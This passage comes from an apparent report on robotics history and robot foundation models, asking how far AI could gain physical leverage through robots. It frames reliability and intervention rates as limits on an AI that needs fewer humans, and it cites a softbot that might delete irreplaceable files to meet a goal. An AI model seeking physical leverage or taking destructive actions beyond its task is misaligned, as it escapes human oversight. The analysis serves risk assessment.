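Brooks called his design the *subsumption architecture*. It consists of layers of simple routines, each of which connects sensors to motors and produces some behaviour by itself. Allen, the first robot his group built, had three layers. It measured distances with sonar and tracked its movement with odometry (counting wheel turns).

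The *avoid* layer kept Allen from hitting things. It treated every sonar echo as a push away from the object that returned it, with a strength inversely proportional to the square of the object's distance. The program added up the pushes, and if the combined push was strong enough, the robot moved in its direction. A separate reflex halted the robot if something was right in front of it while it was moving forward. With only this layer running, Allen sat in the middle of a room until somebody approached, then scurried away.

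The *wander* layer generated a random direction about every ten seconds. It added a pull in that direction to the pushes from obstacles, and the sum replaced the avoid layer's steering command. Suppose the pull is straight ahead with a strength of 1 (an invented figure), and the only obstacle is a box in the robot's path. At 2 metres, the box pushes back with a strength of 1/4, leaving a net forward pull of 3/4. At 1 metre, the push and the pull cancel out. If someone slides the box to half a metre away, it pushes back with a strength of 4, and the robot retreats. The halt reflex still works as before.

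The *explore* layer used sonar to find a distant place and headed for it. Its heading replaced the random one from the wander layer, but the program still added the pushes from obstacles, so Allen swerved around a person who stood in the way. The explore layer received no message about the swerve and could detect only from the odometry that the robot was off course. It then sent a corrected heading.

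A higher layer overrode a lower one through a side connection to one of the lower layer's wires. A message on the side connection replaced the original signal for only two clock ticks, or about 0.08 seconds on most of Brooks's robots, so the higher layer had to keep sending messages to stay in control. If the explore layer stopped sending, the wander layer's signal got through again and the robot went back to wandering.

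This meant that engineers could build and test a robot in stages. Whoever designed the explore layer didn't need to think about collisions, because the avoid layer already handled them. It also meant that no part of Allen contained a plan for crossing a room. The robot repeatedly added a few vectors, and the resulting behaviour would have looked to an observer like an attempt to reach the far corner without hitting anyone.

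### What the robots could do

The design needed very little computing power. Tom and Jerry were two toy cars, each with four infrared sensors that detected only whether something was within a set distance. Their entire three-layer program fitted on a chip with 256 logic gates. One layer steered the car towards moving objects and another stopped it from hitting them, so the cars followed things at a short distance, although nobody had written a routine for that. Moravec calculated that matching the retina would take 1,000 MIPS, but Brooks's group largely avoided needing that much computing power by extracting only the few bits of information each behaviour required.

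Genghis, a six-legged robot 35 centimetres long, walked over rough ground. Brooks added its abilities in layers. It could first stand up, then walk without feedback, then adjust to obstacles by measuring the force on its legs. Another layer accounted for the body's tilt. The controller consisted of 57 small *finite state machines* (simple programs that switch between a fixed set of states), many of them duplicated for each leg. They ran on one eight-bit microprocessor, while three others handled the sensors and motors. Nothing in the program specified the path of the body. In a later experiment, Genghis learned to coordinate its leg-lifting routines, using falls as negative feedback.

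Manipulation was a harder test. The robot Herbert was supposed to find soda cans around an office and bring them back. It had 24 slow processors, 30 infrared sensors for avoiding obstacles, and an arm with more sensors on the hand. Seventeen finite state machines controlled the arm without sending messages to one another, so one movement could lead to the next only by changing what the sensors detected. Brooks reports that when the robot was parked in front of a can, the arm reliably found the can and picked it up, even with clutter around.

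Herbert did much worse on the whole job. Gat describes it as very unreliable and writes that there is no record of it ever retrieving a can without a mistake. The two accounts are compatible because errors accumulate over a long task. A robot that gets each of five stages right 90% of the time will get through all five only 59% of the time. Gat still considered Herbert impressive by the standards of 1998 and thought that no other robot built purely on subsumption had matched it.

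Brooks's approach did better at movement than at handling objects, as robotics generally has since. Reacting quickly was evidently enough for walking over rubble, but not for a task in which each stage depends on the one before.

### Improvising in a video game

Philip Agre and David Chapman, also at MIT, were interested in everyday human activity, which they thought was mostly routine rather than planned. In *Pengi* (1987), they accept that people often make and follow plans, but argue that underneath any planning, a person is continually deciding what to do now. They wrote a program, also called Pengi, to show how far such improvisation could go.

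Pengi played a video game called Pengo, in which the player steers a penguin through a maze of ice blocks while bees chase it. Either side can kick a block to make it slide, and the block kills any bee or penguin it hits. In the course notes *Situated Activity*, Spector compares two ways to program an escape. The first is a plan to find the direction away from the nearest bee, run that way until the penguin reaches a wall, then kick through it. The second, which Pengi's designers preferred, uses separate routines: run away when a bee is chasing you, and kick through a wall if you run into one. The penguin may run and kick repeatedly, although neither routine specifies repetition. If a sliding block kills the bee halfway through, the penguin has no reason to keep running, whereas a program following the plan blindly would still go and kick the wall.

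The program's visual system could place six markers on objects in the game. For instance, it could mark the bee nearest the penguin and follow that bee even when it was no longer the nearest. A network of logic gates combined the results into signals such as "a projectile is about to hit the penguin from the north". Other gates suggested actions, and a fixed order of priority settled conflicts between them.

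Pengi represented objects by their role at that moment, such as "the block I'm pushing", while a traditional planner would have given every object a name, such as bee 23 or block 213, and coordinates. Pengi's approach saved a lot of computation, because the same rule applied to whichever block the penguin was pushing, and the program didn't have to search through combinations of named objects.

Pengi is weaker evidence against planning than it first appears. It could work out some consequences of an action in advance, such as where a kicked block would go. It also received a list of icons rather than the pixels on the screen, so its designers had solved the perceptual problem for it, which is what Brooks accused traditional AI of doing. Pengi shows that a program can act sensibly in a fast-changing situation without making a plan, but not that such a program could get the information it needs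 from a camera.

Matthew Ginsberg attacked a related idea, the "universal plan", which specifies in advance what to do in every possible situation, and he extended his criticism to Pengi. Listing every situation is difficult because the number grows very quickly. Thirty yes-or-no facts allow more than a billion combinations. In *Penguins Can Make Cake*, Chapman defended Pengi against the comparison. Pengi's role-based descriptions reduce the number of cases a designer has to consider, but only for a task like Pengo, in which most of what matters is on the screen.

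### What a creature without concepts cannot do

The cognitive scientist David Kirsh wrote the most careful early reply, which he submitted in November 1987 but the journal didn't print until 1991. In *Today the earwig, tomorrow man*, Kirsh (1991) asks whether 97% of human activity works without concepts, as he took Brooks to believe. That share seems hard to measure, but the argument doesn't depend on the exact figure.

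Kirsh granted much of Brooks's case. He thought a "startling amount" of intelligent activity could be done without reasoning, and his example was a jigsaw puzzle. If the shapes and pictures leave only one place for each piece, a person can finish the puzzle by looking carefully, without working out a strategy. This is difficult visual work, but it takes little thought. Someone who knows where and when to look can often manage without a model.

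However, Kirsh thought that wandering and avoiding obstacles were poor evidence about the rest of intelligence. On his account, a creature has a concept if it can recognize a property that different things share and consider whether other things might have it too. Someone with the concept "red" understands that an apple or a car could be red, even when neither is in sight. Concepts also let a person recognize that the man in the mirror is the man standing across the room. Kirsh argued that some kinds of perception, learning and control are impossible without concepts, and that others would require much more computation.

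He added that thinking with concepts doesn't have to mean building a detailed model and planning with it. People also remember similar cases, take advice, leave themselves reminders and imagine what might happen. If someone tells a can-collecting robot to leave the cans on one particular desk until Friday, the robot has to combine ideas about cans, a desk and a day, then apply them later, when that person has gone. It can't discover that it should wait until Friday by looking at the world. The philosopher Andy Clark later called tasks "representation-hungry" if they concern distant, abstract or non-existent things.

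Kirsh also denied that thinking with concepts must be slow, since people choose among dozens of words in a few hundred milliseconds as they speak. This is a good reply to the claim that thought is too slow to guide action, but it didn't help roboticists much because Kirsh admitted that how people do it was a complete mystery.

Meanwhile, Brooks's own group was building robots with some memory. Maja Matarić's robot Toto used sonar to find its way around an office. When it found a new landmark, it assigned an unused part of its control network to it and recorded which other landmarks were next to it. It could then find routes between landmarks by passing signals through the network. Toto had no central map, but it represented places it could not currently sense, which is part of what Kirsh was asking for.

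Philosophers and cognitive scientists disagreed. Vera and Simon (1993), in *Situated Action*, defended symbols and planning, while Müller (2007), in *Is there a future for AI without representation?*, still found Brooks's proposal promising for intelligent agents, though not for conscious ones. Kirsh's reply matters for an AI's power because pursuing a goal for months means dealing with things that are mostly out of sight. A purely reactive machine could do that only if somebody had arranged its surroundings to prompt each step.

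### Situated without a body

In *Intelligence without Robots* (1993), Oren Etzioni of the University of Washington objected to the emphasis on bodies, arguing that robots are neither necessary nor sufficient for studying complete agents in real environments. Operating systems and databases are real environments too. Programs that act in them are much cheaper to build and test than robots, and researchers can use them to study planning with incomplete information without first spending years on cameras and wheels.

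He and his colleagues built such a program, called a *softbot*, short for software robot. Etzioni and Weld (1994), in *A Softbot-Based Interface to the Internet*, describe how it handled a request to send some budget memos to Mitchell at CMU. Its records listed one Mitchell, but there could be others, so it ran a command that listed everyone of that name at the university and asked the user to choose if there were several. It then worked out how to deliver the memos. One directory service needed a person's city or institution to find their email address, so if this was missing, the softbot first searched for it elsewhere. If one internet service was down, the softbot tried another.

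Unlike Allen or Pengi, the softbot planned. It took goals written in formal logic and searched for a sequence of commands that would achieve them, revising the sequence as it learned more. A program can therefore respond to a live environment, as Brooks wanted, and still use the symbols and plans he distrusted.

Brooks could fairly have replied that the internet is much like Shakey's rooms. Every file has an exact name, and a command usually either works or returns an error message. Engineers have already divided the environment into the symbols that a planner needs, so success there is little evidence that a robot could cope in a kitchen. But they did this for their own purposes, not to help the softbot, and a great deal of the world's work now takes place in such environments.

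Brooks accepted that a system could be situated without being embodied. His example in *New Approaches to Robotics* was an airline reservation system, which answers thousands of requests a second from a changing database but interacts with the world only by sending and receiving messages. His example of a system that is embodied but not situated was an industrial spray-painting robot, which repeats stored movements without perceiving the shape of the object in front of it.

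The example makes it harder to use Brooks's critique to argue that AI's power is limited. A reservation system can't move physical objects, but its records help determine who gets on an aeroplane, because airline staff and passengers act on them. The painting robot moves a heavy arm all day but has no influence beyond its workstation.

Etzioni and Weld worried that a softbot might do harm while satisfying a request. If a user asked it to bring disk use below 90%, for example, it might delete irreplaceable files. They proposed that it should refuse to make destructive changes, but they had not yet implemented their safety rules. The softbot could also produce a small physical effect by printing a file. If asked to use any free printer in the building, it would look up the printers and check each one until it found one free.

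### Layers with a planner on top

In robotics, subsumption was an immediate success and then seemed to reach a limit. Gat recalls that Brooks's robots were "zipping around the lab like R2D2" while the older robots were still computing their plans. But Gat also quotes a critique by Hartley, who had tried the method and found that higher layers interfered with the inner workings of lower ones, so even a small change to a low-level behaviour could mean redesigning the whole controller. Hartley also found that very similar situations could require different actions depending on the context, which a robot that only reacts to its sensors cannot determine.

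Gat attributes part of the trouble to a lack of memory. Sonar can bounce off a smooth wall at an angle, so that no echo returns and the wall seems to vanish. A purely reactive robot may then drive into it. A robot with memory would do better to assume that a wall it detected a moment ago is still there. Even if the world is its own best model, a robot has access to it only through sensors, which are often wrong.

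At least three groups arrived at a similar solution around 1990. They gave the robot three programs that run at the same time:

- The *controller* links sensors to motors in a fast loop, as Brooks recommended, and keeps almost no memory.
- The *sequencer* remembers what has happened so far and chooses which behaviour the controller should use next.
- The *deliberator* makes predictions and plans, and can take its time, because the other two keep the robot running meanwhile.

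For example, if a robot had to fetch a cup from another room, the deliberator might choose a route. The sequencer would have the controller follow a wall, then go through a doorway. If the doorway was blocked, the controller would signal the failure and the sequencer would try something else. Gat thought engineers should design behaviours to detect their own failures, since nobody can build one that never fails.

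Brooks dismissed hybrids of this kind in 1991. He thought the reactive part added a little performance but only postponed the point at which the reasoning part would fail. By 1998, Gat could describe the three-layer design as the de facto standard. He was hardly neutral, having developed one of the three versions himself, but separate groups had reached the same design, which is some evidence that robots needed it. Tooth, a layered robot from 1989, also supports his view. Its higher layers advised the lower ones instead of overriding them, and it collected foam cups through many dozens of trials without failing. (Gat concedes that Herbert had attempted a much harder task.) But Tooth's builders had to rewrite its program to give it a different job, so they later added a sequencer and a planner.

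Robot vacuum cleaners had a similar history. Kirsh had listed vacuuming among the skills that Brooks's theory was meant to cover. The early Roombas from iRobot, a company that Brooks co-founded, cleaned without a map of the house. They wandered, followed walls and turned away from whatever they bumped into. This works for floors because the order of cleaning doesn't matter and a robot that misses a patch will probably cross it later. Later models added maps, which let owners send the robot to a particular room.

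### Learned controllers

Robots that learn have revived Brooks's idea in a form he didn't anticipate. The policy Kripner and Straka used to move the king maps camera images to joint positions, with no separate planner or hand-written model of the board. It uses new images about every two-thirds of a second, where a sense-model-plan-act robot might have taken minutes. The policy also receives a label for the current stage of the move. The label does part of the sequencer's job by distinguishing stages where the same view of the board calls for different movements, a problem Hartley had complained about.

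Brooks expected engineers to design each behaviour and add it to the ones already working. In 1990 he called his approach "completely unrelated" to neural networks, and he later wrote that machine learning had become a bandwagon and did not cover even a tiny part of what human learning can do. But the chess arm relied on a neural network to link sight to movement. Vision-language-action models of this kind start from networks that have learned from huge amounts of text and pictures, and they hold far more information about the world than Brooks thought a robot needed. Their ability to follow an instruction that combines a piece and two squares looks more like what Kirsh meant by having concepts than like anything in Allen or Genghis.

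His bolder claim, that intelligence requires physical grounding, has fared worse. He wrote in 1990 that "typed input and output are no longer of interest" because they are not physically grounded. Language models that learned mainly from text now solve mathematics problems at a gold-medal level. For the question of power, these abilities matter more than whether they count as real intelligence, which someone could still deny.

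A narrower version of the claim still has some merit. Brooks warned that symbols developed without physical grounding would not match a robot's sensors and motors. Roughly this happened with the chess arm, whose model needed thousands of demonstrations before it could use what it had learned elsewhere to move one piece. But Brooks was wrong that grounding had to come first. Researchers can evidently add it to a model that already handles language, although the chess arm's failures suggest that this is still difficult.

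## How do robot foundation models turn sight and language into movement?

Brooks's group wrote its robots' behaviours by hand, and each robot needed its own program. Engineers try to avoid that work with a *robot foundation model*, a single large neural network trained on varied robot and internet data to serve many tasks and robot bodies. The vision-language-action model that moved the chess king is one example. If such models work well, the sensorimotor gap could shrink for many tasks at once, because nobody would have to program each skill separately.

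### From camera image to motor command

Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026), in *π0.7*, describe a recent model of that name from Physical Intelligence. It has about 5 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Suppose a robot has to peel vegetables. The model controls it as follows:

1. Cameras on the front of the robot and on each wrist take pictures. The model receives these along with up to six earlier frames from each camera, the angles of the robot's joints, and a text that gives the task ("peel vegetables") and the next step ("pick up the peeler").
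2. A vision encoder turns each picture into lists of numbers, in the format that a language model uses for words. A pretrained vision-language model, Google's Gemma 3, then processes the pictures and text together.
3. A smaller network, the *action expert*, uses the results to produce a *chunk* of 50 actions. Each action gives a target for every joint and gripper.
4. A simple controller drives the motors towards each target in turn.

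Most of the robots carry out 50 actions a second, so a chunk covers one second of movement. Like the chess arm, the robot performs only some of the actions, here 15 or 25, before it switches to a new chunk. It has to keep moving while the model computes that chunk, so Ai and colleagues simulated delays of up to 0.24 seconds during training to teach the model to continue a movement already under way.

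Most of this design has become standard. Engineers disagree more about how a network that learned to produce words should produce movements.

### Movements written as text

The simplest method is to treat movements as words. *RT-2* (Brohan, Brown and colleagues, 2023) did this with the first vision-language-action model, built at Google DeepMind. The researchers started with models that could answer questions about pictures. They then added training examples in which the question was what the robot should do to carry out an instruction, and the answer was a string of eight numbers. One number indicated whether to stop, three how far to move the hand, three how far to rotate it, and one how far to open the gripper.

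A language model chooses from a fixed list of *tokens* (words or pieces of words), so Brohan and colleagues divided the range of each movement into 256 equal bins and gave each bin a token. If the range for one direction were 10 cm, each bin would be about 0.39 mm wide, and rounding to the middle of a bin would cause an error of at most 0.2 mm. That is precise enough for many tasks, since the chess king toppled only when the grasp was a few millimetres off.

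Speed was a bigger problem. The largest version of RT-2 had 55 billion parameters, ran on Google's servers and produced only one to three actions a second. At that rate, a hand moving at 10 cm a second would travel at least 3 cm between commands. A version with 5 billion parameters produced about five actions a second.

People recorded the robot data with 13 robots over 17 months in an office kitchen, demonstrating seven skills such as picking up an object or opening a drawer. Brohan and colleagues compared RT-2 with RT-1, a much smaller model that learned from the same robot data but didn't start from a vision-language model. They ran about 6,000 trials across all their experiments. The table gives the success rates of RT-1 and two versions of RT-2 that started from different vision-language models.

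| Test | RT-1 | RT-2 (55 billion parameters) | RT-2 (12 billion parameters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks from the training data | 92 | 91 | 93 |
| New objects, easy | 31 | 70 | 84 |
| New objects, hard | 43 | 62 | 76 |
| New backgrounds, easy | 71 | 96 | 75 |
| New backgrounds, hard | 9 | 48 | 71 |
| New surroundings, easy | 26 | 63 | 36 |
| New surroundings, hard | 14 | 35 | 33 |
| Average of the new conditions | 32 | 62 | 62 |

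RT-2 was no better than RT-1 at familiar tasks, but it succeeded about twice as often under new conditions. MOO, which used a vision-language model only to mark the right object in the picture, averaged 35% under those conditions. The hard new surroundings were only an office desk with things like monitors on it, and both versions of RT-2 failed there about two times in three. The smaller version may have had an advantage, because its original training included robot images similar to some of the test scenes, though not the movements.

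### Movements made from noise

A robot reaching past a cup can go left or right of it. If people demonstrated both and a network learned to output the average, the robot would hit the cup. RT-2 could avoid this by choosing one token over another, but generating tokens one at a time is slow. *Flow matching* can also produce one of several good movements, and it generates all the actions in a chunk together.

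Black, Brown and colleagues (2024), in *π0*, used flow matching to control robots at up to 50 actions a second. During training, they mixed recorded movements with random noise, and the network learned how to change the mixture to get back to the recording. Training makes the following quantity as small as possible:

L(θ) = E ‖v_θ(A^τ, o) − (A − ε)‖²

Here the mixture is A^τ = τA + (1 − τ)ε. The symbols have these meanings:

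- A is a recorded chunk of 50 actions.
- o is what the robot observed at the start of the chunk, which includes the camera images, the instruction and the joint angles.
- ε is a chunk of the same size filled with random numbers.
- τ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the mixture is real movement. In A^τ it is a label, not a power.
- v_θ is the network's output, and θ stands for its parameters.
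- A − ε is the correct output, the change that leads from the noise to the recorded movement.
- ‖ ‖² adds up the squared errors, and E averages them over many recordings, noise samples and values of τ.
- L is the resulting average error.

(Black and colleagues print the correct output as ε − A, but their own procedure for generating movements works only with the opposite sign.)

For example, suppose a chunk were a single joint angle, with a recorded value of 10 degrees and a noise value of 2. At τ = 0.5 the mixture is 6, and the correct output is 10 − 2 = 8. A running robot has no recording to mix in, so it starts from pure noise and takes ten steps, each adding a tenth of the network's output. If the network correctly outputs 8 at every step, ten steps of 0.8 move the value from 2 to 10.

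With a real chunk, the starting noise doesn't indicate which movement the network should produce, so its first outputs point towards an average of the possible movements. As the chunk takes shape, it fits fewer of them. One sample of noise may lead to a movement to the left of the cup and another to a movement to the right.

Black and colleagues tested π0 on five tasks, including folding a shirt, bagging groceries and clearing a table, with ten trials per task and partial credit for incomplete work. It was nearly perfect at folding shirts and at the easier version of clearing a table. It did far better than two earlier models, OpenVLA and Octo, trained on the same data. π0 had trained for longer, but a version trained for no more steps than the other two still beat them. OpenVLA was at a disadvantage because it predicted actions as tokens and could not produce them in chunks. Ten trials are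 too few to establish that a robot is reliable, since one that fails a quarter of the time would still succeed ten times in a row in about 6% of such tests.

According to *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), flow matching is now the usual choice in leading systems. Tokens are still in use because the two methods work well together. A new action expert starts with random parameters, and its early errors can damage what the vision-language model has learned. The π0.7 team prevented this by training the vision-language model on action tokens and keeping the expert's errors from altering it. The expert still uses the vision-language model's results and produces the actual movements by flow matching.

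X Square Robot (2026), a company in Shenzhen, also trains its model with tokens and uses flow matching to move the robot. It tested the model, Wall-OSS-0.5, on 17 real tasks without further training for any of them. By the company's own figures, average progress on tasks outside the training data rose from 24.2 to 53.6 as general training went on, on a scale where 100 appears to mean a finished task. The model finished slightly lower, at 50.0, on the tasks it had trained on, so the unfamiliar ones were probably easier.

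### One model for many bodies

If every robot had to learn from its own recordings, each new design would start with almost no data. In 2023 a project called Open X-Embodiment pooled more than a million recordings from 22 types of robot at 21 institutions and put them in a common format. Kadam and Parsa report that many academic groups now train on this collection, while most companies rely mainly on their own data.

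Robots with different numbers of joints need commands of different lengths. Black and colleagues represented every action in π0 as 18 numbers, enough for their most complicated robot, which had two arms, two grippers, a moving base and an adjustable torso. For simpler robots, they filled the unused places with zeros. They also limited the influence of tasks with a lot of data, such as folding laundry, by giving each combination of task and robot a weight of n^0.43, where n is the number of samples. A combination with 100 times as much data therefore counted only about seven times as much.

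Ai and colleagues tested how well a skill transfers to a different robot. They had recorded people folding shirts with small, light robot arms. They then used π0.7 to fold shirts with a pair of UR5e arms, which are longer and much heavier. The training data contained no laundry folding with those arms. People using the small robot usually tilted the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, but π0.7 grasped the cloth from straight above, which suited the larger arms better.

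Ten experienced operators tried the same task by teleoperation. They averaged 375 hours of practice with robots but had never folded a shirt with the UR5e arms. They succeeded 80.6% of the time, and π0.7 succeeded 80% of the time. On average, the operators completed 90.9% of the task and π0.7 completed 85.6%. This is good evidence that some skills carry over between quite different machines. People could then record demonstrations on cheap arms that are easy to steer and use the results on industrial ones. However, Physical Intelligence ran the test itself, and the results don't show that π0.7 folds as well as an operator who has practised this task on these arms, let alone a person using their hands.

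### Collecting the data

Teleoperation is still the most direct source of data, because it records the pictures and the commands together. The amounts have grown quickly. In 2024, π0 was trained on about 10,000 hours of robot data. Kadam and Parsa report that a later model, LingBot-VLA, kept improving as its developers increased its data from 3,000 to 20,000 hours. *XPolicyLab* (2026) cites a July 2026 paper on Xiaomi-Robotics-1, and that paper's title gives a figure of more than 100,000 hours of real-world recordings. That is about 11 years, or 11 times the largest teleoperated dataset that Goldberg knew of in 2025, but still far short of the 100,000 years in his comparison.

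Video of people is much cheaper than robot data. Nvidia trained GR00T N1.7 partly on 20,000 hours of first-person video. Such video contains no motor commands, which was Goldberg's objection to it. To work around this, some researchers train a model to learn compact codes for the actions in a video, then train a small decoder on robot data to convert those codes into motor commands. This method needs less robot data, but the decoder can't restore details that the video didn't show.

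Simulation can supply millions of examples. Kadam and Parsa list 780,000 simulated recordings for GR00T N1 and 7.2 million for Alibaba's Qwen-VLA. Developers can also mix sources. According to Alibaba's announcement in Zawya's *Entering the physical AI era*, the company trained Qwen-RobotManip on over 38,000 hours of public data. The data came from robot datasets, videos of people handling objects, and recordings that Alibaba synthesized by converting human movements into robot ones.

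The variety of training data may matter more than the total hours. Ai and colleagues trained one version of π0.7 without the fifth of their data with the most varied tasks, and another without a random fifth. The first version did much worse on short tasks it had not trained on.

### Learning from good and bad attempts

Robots also produce data whenever they work or are tested, but much of it shows them making mistakes. A model that imitated all of it would learn the mistakes too.

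Physical Intelligence's π*0.6, from 2025, addressed this with RECAP, a method Kadam and Parsa summarize. It combines people's demonstrations, the robot's own attempts, and corrections from experts who stepped in. A second network, the *value function*, learns to estimate how well an attempt is going. An action's *advantage* is how much better or worse it turned out than the value function predicted. The policy receives the advantage as an extra input during training, so it can learn from poor actions without treating them as examples to follow.

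The company used RECAP for folding laundry, making espresso and assembling boxes. On the hardest of these tasks, successes per hour more than doubled and the failure rate fell by about half.

π0.7 uses a simpler version of the idea. People scored recordings from 1 to 5 for quality and marked the stretches that contained mistakes. These labels became part of the text that the model received, along with the length of the recording. When the robot is working, the text always asks for a quality of 5 and no mistakes.

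To test whether the labels helped, Ai and colleagues sorted their laundry recordings by quality and speed. They then trained models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% of the recordings and on all of them, with and without labels. Performance kept improving as they added worse recordings with labels, but adding them without labels could make the robot worse.

The training data for π0.7 included attempts by the specialized π*0.6 models, and π0.7 performed about as well as each specialist on that specialist's task. It completed more laundry and boxes per hour than the specialists did. A general model can therefore learn a skill from recordings of another model that acquired it by practice, without repeating the practice.

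### Slow reasoning and fast control

Larger models tend to interpret a scene better but run more slowly. RT-2's average success rate under new conditions rose from 44% to about 62% when its size grew from 5 to 55 billion parameters. *ScaleVLA* (2026) presents a model with 552 billion parameters, about a hundred times the size of π0.7. Slow models are a problem for controlling a robot's hand, which can't go several seconds without a new command.

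Many developers therefore divide the work, much as Gat's robots had a deliberator for planning and a controller for movement. Google DeepMind's first Gemini Robotics model, from 2025, ran a large vision-language model in a data centre and a smaller network for movement on the robot. In Nvidia's GR00T N1, a slow vision-language model sends its internal results to a fast action network, and Nvidia trained the two together. Google DeepMind still uses a separate reasoning model in its more recent systems. The Decoder's *Google Deepmind unveils Gemini Robotics 2 to power robots of all shapes* describes Gemini Robotics ER 2 as a higher-level control system for robots. Google DeepMind released ER 2 with Gemini Robotics 2, a vision-language-action model that the company says can control robots ranging from tabletop arms to full humanoids.

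The slow part can also communicate in words, which lets a person take its place. Ai and colleagues used this to teach π0.7 to cook a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task for which they had recorded no robot demonstrations. Just asking the robot to do it didn't work, because the job had many stages and could take five minutes. So a person worked out the steps and coached the robot through them, without steering its arms, using instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". The researchers then trained a high-level model on records of such coaching. On five new tasks, the robot did about as well with this model's instructions as with a person's.

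An instruction like "open the fridge door" can leave out important details, such as where to hold the handle. π0.7 can therefore also use a *world model*, a network that predicts how a scene will change. The world model generates images of what each camera should show once the robot has completed the next step, and the action expert generates movements to match them. The images are replaced whenever the step changes or four seconds have passed.

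In one test, the robot had to move food from a microwave to a fridge. All its recordings of that job showed food going from fridge to microwave, and a model trained on them tends to repeat that sequence whatever the instruction. Success in this test depended on the world model's pictures. The world model had started as a general image generator, so it could draw food in a fridge without training on recordings of a robot putting it there.

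Other developers use world models to produce training data. Alibaba says its Qwen-RobotWorld can generate artificial video and let a robot simulate the result of an action before carrying it out. These systems are partly consistent with Brooks's preference for using the world as its own model, since they keep checking their predictions against new camera images. But he didn't expect robots to benefit from simulating what comes next.

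### Unfamiliar kitchens and bedrooms

Ai and colleagues tested π0.7 in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. They set up 14 scenarios, such as tidying objects or cleaning up a spill, and gave the robot three to six instructions in each. It followed a larger share of the instructions than either of Physical Intelligence's earlier models, π0.5 and π0.6.

In the π0.7 experiments, success rates were often above 90% for familiar tasks, but between 60% and 80% for new tasks or new combinations of task and robot. This drop is smaller than RT-2's in 2023, from over 90% to 62%, even though π0.7's tasks were much harder. The comparison is rough because the two teams chose different tests.

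It is also hard to tell whether a task is new to a robot. Ai and colleagues admit that their dataset is so large that it may contain related skills under another label or as an incidental part of another task. They argue that this matters little in practice if the robot can do the job. That is reasonable if the goal is to cook a sweet potato, but whether a task is new matters more for predicting what robots will soon be able to do, because a model that recombines familiar skills may still fail at a task that needs an entirely unfamiliar movement.

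### What text and pictures supply

Pretraining on text and images helps robots work out which object an instruction refers to. Brohan and colleagues gave RT-2 instructions that depended on knowledge missing from the robot data, such as moving a banana near the sum of two plus one, or moving a can to the person with glasses. The larger version of RT-2 succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 17% for RT-1. A 5-billion-parameter version trained from scratch on robot data averaged 9% success under new conditions, compared with 42% for a version of the same size that started from a vision-language model.

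Robots can also lose this knowledge during training. NEO-VLA is a model from Nanyang Technological University, SenseTime Research and Ropedia. According to DoNews' *NEO‑VLA推出原生视觉‑语言‑动作机器人策略* (2026), further training on robot data alone destroyed its ability to understand and produce text. It then succeeded in 10.7% of trials in a simulated test with altered scenes, compared with 69.4% when the researchers mixed ordinary image and language examples into the training.

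However, a robot can recognise an object without knowing how to handle it. Brohan and colleagues found that RT-2 learned no new movements from web data. When asked to push a pen, one version went to the right object, but the pen rolled off the table because the robot had practised only with blocks. RT-2 also did badly at wiping with a towel, folding, and grasping things by the handle. Similarly, Kadam and Parsa report that web data helped π0.5 mainly with objects missing from the robot data and had no statistically significant effect on its overall success. Recordings from other robots and other places mattered more than web data in unfamiliar homes.

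In a more direct comparison, Physical Intelligence also trained an ordinary vision-language model on the demonstrations for each of its household challenges, but without the general robot training that its own model had received. The ordinary model completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average. The company says this is because people don't write down how to move an arm to clean a greasy pan. So the tacit knowledge that programmers couldn't put into code is also missing from the text that language models learn from.

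Even most robot data doesn't include touch. π0 and π0.7 receive camera images, text and joint angles, but no measurements of pressure on the gripper, and they output positions rather than forces. A robot can still press on something by aiming for a point slightly below its surface, because the controller pushes harder the further a joint is from its target. This indirect control is enough for π0.7 to peel carrots and make a peanut butter sandwich, presumably because the camera images and joint angles show well enough how the task is going.

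A camera can't show how firmly a gripper is holding a glass, whereas a person would feel the glass begin to slip before seeing it move. Some researchers have begun to add force measurements to their models. Ai and colleagues cite one such model, TA-VLA, which takes account of the torque in a robot's joints. But force readings are much scarcer than pictures.

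## How reliable are robots outside demonstrations?

In the developers' tests described so far, recent robots succeeded in half to more than nine-tenths of their attempts, with people on hand to set up the scene. An AI that relied on robots for physical leverage would need them to keep working when nobody was there. The most relevant measure is the *intervention rate*, how often a person must step in to correct or rescue a robot. Companies publish this rate much less often than they publish videos of their robots.

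### What a video can hide

Newman (2026), in *14 Reasons Robotics is Hard*, points out that there is no robot equivalent of ChatGPT that ordinary people can try, so most people, including most AI researchers, have to judge robots by demonstration videos. He warns that a video may show the one success in 100 attempts. The company may also have arranged the scene to avoid whatever the robot can't do, or edited the footage to make the robot look faster and more reliable.

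Choosing the best take can make a robot look much more reliable than it is. A robot that succeeds in 10% of attempts has an 88% chance of succeeding at least once in twenty. A company can therefore film for an afternoon and get a successful take of almost any task its robot occasionally completes.

Teleoperation is hard to spot because an arm folding a shirt looks similar whether software or a person is controlling it. At a Tesla event in October 2024, remote human operators helped the company's Optimus humanoids serve drinks and chat with guests. A teleoperated demonstration provides good evidence about a robot's motors and hands, but little evidence of whether the robot could do the job by itself.

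Even an honest, uncut demonstration usually involves few attempts. If a robot's true failure rate is p, its chance of completing a task twenty times in a row is (1 − p)^20, which is 5% when p is about 14%. By the usual statistical standard, twenty straight successes therefore can't rule out a failure rate of almost 14%. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% would take 299 straight successes, and the result would apply only to conditions like those of the test.

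### Errors over a whole shift

Most jobs have many steps, and errors accumulate, as they did for Brooks's can-collecting robot Herbert. A robot that gets each of ten steps right 95% of the time completes all ten only 60% of the time. To complete the job 99% of the time, it would have to get each step right 99.9% of the time.

Even a low failure rate can produce many failures over a working day. A robot that performs one action every ten seconds for eight hours performs 2,880 actions. If 99% of them succeed, it fails about 29 times, or once every 17 minutes. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, make a similar calculation for a robot that makes 10,000 movements a day. At 99%, it makes 100 mistakes a day, which could be costly in a factory and deadly in a hospital.

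These calculations assume that every failure is separate and needs a person to fix it. But a robot that notices it has dropped a towel can pick it up again. If the robot corrected nine out of ten of its own mistakes, the 29 failures would lead to about three interventions. One person can also look after several robots. If each of the 29 failures took two minutes to fix, one person could in principle look after eight robots, though somewhat fewer in practice because two robots will sometimes need help at once.

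A 99% success rate may be enough to run a warehouse profitably, since most failures there mean a dropped parcel. Robots this reliable would reduce the number of people an AI needs, perhaps by a lot, but someone would still have to be in the building.

### Holson's Robot Olympics

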